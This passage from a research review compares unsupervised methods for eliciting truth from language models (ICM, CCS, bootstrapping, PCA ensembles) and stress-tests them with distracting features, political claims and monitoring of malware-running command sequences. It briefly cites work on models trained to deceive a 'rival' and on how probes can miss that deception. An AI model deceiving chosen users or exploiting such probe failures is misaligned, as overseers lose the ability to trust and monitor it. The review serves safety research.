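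EleutherAI still thinks paraphrase invariance is worth trying again, because its rationale is more likely to hold for future, more capable models. Marks and Tegmark's results give this some support, since surface features dominated in their smallest Llama-2 model and truth dominated in the largest. But characters' beliefs also become easier to read in larger models.

### Searching for labels instead of a direction

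*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, summarises internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method that does not use activations. ICM searches for a set of labels that a model can predict from one another. For example, suppose a dataset includes the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. If the prompt labels the first claim "True", a model that has learned the concept of harmlessness should give "True" a high probability for the second.

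The full account, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, defines the score of a set of labels as

U = αP − I

For each example, the method puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. P is the sum of these logarithms. For 100 labels, P is about −11 if each has a probability of 0.9, and about −51 if each has a probability of 0.6. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled correct. The team usually set α to 50, which gives P most of the weight.

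There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the rest.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, compare the consistent combinations and use the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks.

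At the start, the search accepts a 5-point drop in the score 61 per cent of the time. By the hundredth step, when T is about 1.8, it accepts such a drop 6 per cent of the time. Because the search can accept lower scores and return to examples it has already labelled, it can undo early mistakes. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

The team then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had found. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of this method, CCS, and fine-tuning on labels from outside the model.

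| Task | Llama 3.1 model for ICM | CCS | ICM | External labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8B | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 70B | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's judgement per example) |

ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points, even though the CCS scores use the best layer and the better sign. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while CCS only fits a direction in fixed activations. A labelled linear probe on the same activations would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

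Some evidence suggests that the search objective is not the main cause. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues trained a linear probe with an objective modelled on mutual predictability. The probe did about as well as CCS and often came close to a probe trained on labels. They explain that both objectives reward a wide margin between two groups of texts, which CCS does through its confidence loss.

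### ICM on larger models

ICM became more accurate with larger models. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than correct labels with Llama 8B but about as well with the 70B model. The team also used it to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that further training can favour the better ones. With 512 training examples, average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 63 per cent with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 74 per cent with the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 examples, it rose from 69 to 79 per cent.

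ICM did better with the stronger model, but training on human labels improved more. With 5,000 examples, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on Haiku but fell behind them on Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 per cent. These tests measure which response people prefer, so they only partly measure truth.

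ICM also failed on a task designed to defeat it. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than guessing, because neither the task description nor the model's general idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. The researchers conclude that ICM can't elicit a skill or concept that isn't salient to the pretrained model. People who hadn't been told the rule would fail too, so a test would be more informative if both the true labels and another coherent set of labels were available.

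*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to find such alternative sets on purpose. Its prompts named a country or an American political affiliation, and ICM inferred that group's answers to survey questions. Given these inferred answers as examples, Llama-3.1-70B predicted the group's views on new questions with 71.7 per cent accuracy for countries and 81.9 per cent for political affiliations. With real survey answers as examples, its accuracy was 71.2 and 81.0 per cent.

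This is useful for representing a group's opinions, but it shows that coherent labels can describe those opinions, not only the truth. If a prompt suggests a point of view, ICM may recover that view. The effect comes from coherence, because equally accurate but less coherent examples led to accuracy about eight points lower on the same surveys.

Mahbub and colleagues also compared two sizes in each of three model families. On the country surveys, only Llama-3.1-70B fully matched real answers, while most of the others recovered half to two thirds of the gain. On three of four datasets, OLMo-3-7B did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples. But the smaller model in every family gained more when the task was to predict which style of response a user would prefer. Larger models therefore seem to help most when the views are hard to infer.

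*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work without labels. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and treats the pretrained model as a prior, so the most coherent behaviours are those with the shortest description given what the model has learned. But a common misconception can also have a short description in a model trained on human text, so the theory doesn't by itself favour truth over popular belief.

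### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the ICM results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On a task of guessing an author's gender, it rose to about 65 per cent, then fell to 60. They confirmed with the ICM team that they had used the same settings, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping the search at its peak accuracy would not be a fair remedy, because finding the peak requires the true labels.

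They also found that methods using much less compute come close to ICM. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example scored within one point of prompts with several correctly labeled ones. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's own answers as examples in the next prompt, recovered much of the benefit of correct labels on GSM8K after two rounds. On both datasets, fine-tuning on the model's first answers, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

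Matching the accuracy reached with correct labels was not a very demanding standard, because the experiments used fewer than 3,000 training examples. Fine-tuning on more than ten times as many correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points. The label-free methods that use little compute gained less from the extra data, and the accuracy of some fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that scale.

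Some of ICM's 28-point lead over CCS on TruthfulQA may come from leaked labels. The dataset contains several answers to each question, and Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency check uses the correct labels to group them. Two answers can receive the same label only if they are both true or both false. For one question about European cities, every answer in a group is false, so recognising one as false settles the rest. The search still has to decide which group is true, but the correct labels already determine how the answers are divided.

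### Distractions in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues designed their stress tests around conditions absent from standard benchmarks. They compared CCS, contrast PCA, bootstrapping (a less compute-intensive alternative to ICM) and several other methods. They also tested a labelled probe trained only on easy number comparisons, to see whether it worked on harder questions. All methods used Llama 3.1 8B in the distraction tests.

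The first dataset showed two solutions to a maths problem, one right and one wrong, and asked whether the first was more correct. The team then altered the prompts in one of three ways, each applied to a solution chosen at random. Adding a professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation changed most scores by less than 5 points, and rewriting a solution in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. The team suspects that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model.

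The next dataset, LIAR, consists of comments from a fact-checking website, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. The two sets of labels are uncorrelated. Political leaning was already a distraction, so the team did not need to add one. When they asked whether a comment was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning, as intended. When they asked whether it was factually correct, the results of every method except ensembles of PCA directions still matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

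The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, the results of every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the correct ones, or better. Stating the question clearly was not enough to make the search find the answer to it. Even the labelled probe, which was trained on true and false number comparisons, still picked up politics or toxicity.

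These results suggest that distraction is an ordinary problem rather than a product of artificial prompts. But the tests used only one model size, so they don't show whether larger models are more or less prone to it.

### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

Someone looking for rare misconduct by an AI system will mostly have examples of acceptable behaviour. To simulate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. Their training sets were 50, 99 or 100 per cent safe, and they used both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

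When 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were safe, only the labelled probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Since this probe isn't trained on the command sequences, their imbalance can't affect it. On the 8B model, CCS could reach 0.75 when the training set was balanced.

The difference between 0.67 and 0.87 is one of the few direct comparisons of model size in these tests, and it suggests that a direction learned from easy statements transfers better in a larger model. However, a probe could have separated the safe sequences from the malicious ones partly by style, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

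Label-free methods did poorly even on the balanced set. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to salient features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths overall, so a direction that tracked length would do little to distinguish them.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the politics. The team measured this with

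relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

G is the set of scores for the maths solutions, and X is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the value is 0.5. If they have the same average but the political scores have a tenth of the variance of the maths scores, it is 0.91. A method that separates maths from politics instead of true from false gets a low value, because the distance between the two groups increases Var(X).

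On Llama 3.1 70B, every label-free method and every method using easy labels scored below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS mainly separated the two datasets. Bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

In this test, methods also gave confident answers to questions with no correct answer, so confidence alone would be a poor sign of knowledge. This matters for Burns's proposal to distinguish a model's own conclusions from human opinion by looking for confident answers to questions beyond human ability. The mixture is rather artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, since maths solutions and political claims are easy to tell apart.

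### Ensembles and easy labelled examples

Even when truth is not the most salient feature, it might be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined up to 256 random probes or principal components into an ensemble, in two ways. The first method used no labels. It added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current ensemble on at least half of the training examples. This makes the probes agree with each other, but the ensemble will still track political leaning if most of the probes do.

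The second method gave more weight to probes that did well on the labelled number comparisons. The weight grows exponentially with AUROC, so a probe that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. But if one of 256 probes scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the good probe still gets only 18 per cent of the total weight. The final score also depends on how much each probe's outputs vary. When the team rescaled all the probes to have equal variance, performance with the professor's endorsement got worse.

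Only ensembles of PCA directions avoided political leaning on LIAR, which suggests that a direction for factual accuracy was present but not the most prominent. These ensembles did not solve the problem of toxic comments.

The team also trained one probe on the sum of the CCS loss for the hard questions and an ordinary labelled loss for the number comparisons. They hoped CCS would find features relevant to the task and the labels would rule out the wrong ones. The combined loss sometimes did better than either loss alone, but not reliably. In preliminary tests, adding other easy datasets to the number comparisons made little difference to the labelled probe.

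Part of the difficulty is that easy labels can fit more than one feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows an extreme case in models trained to answer an "ally" truthfully and deceive a "rival". For the ally, the true answer is always the answer the model was trained to give, so labels can't distinguish the two. At the last layer, a probe trained only on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth when the model was deceiving the rival. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, so truth was still readable at that layer.

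Human labels have the same weakness wherever the truth matches what people believe. Examples where common belief is known to be wrong would help, but they would not guarantee that the probe tracks truth on unsettled questions.

A few well-chosen labels can still have a large effect. Mahbub and colleagues took the three countries whose survey answers ICM predicted worst and added real answers to the questions on which ICM was least certain. Four such answers raised accuracy for Nigeria by 33 points to 70 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for four answers to randomly chosen questions. The survey had already collected these answers, but when questions are beyond human ability, the ones on which the search is least certain may be those that nobody can label.
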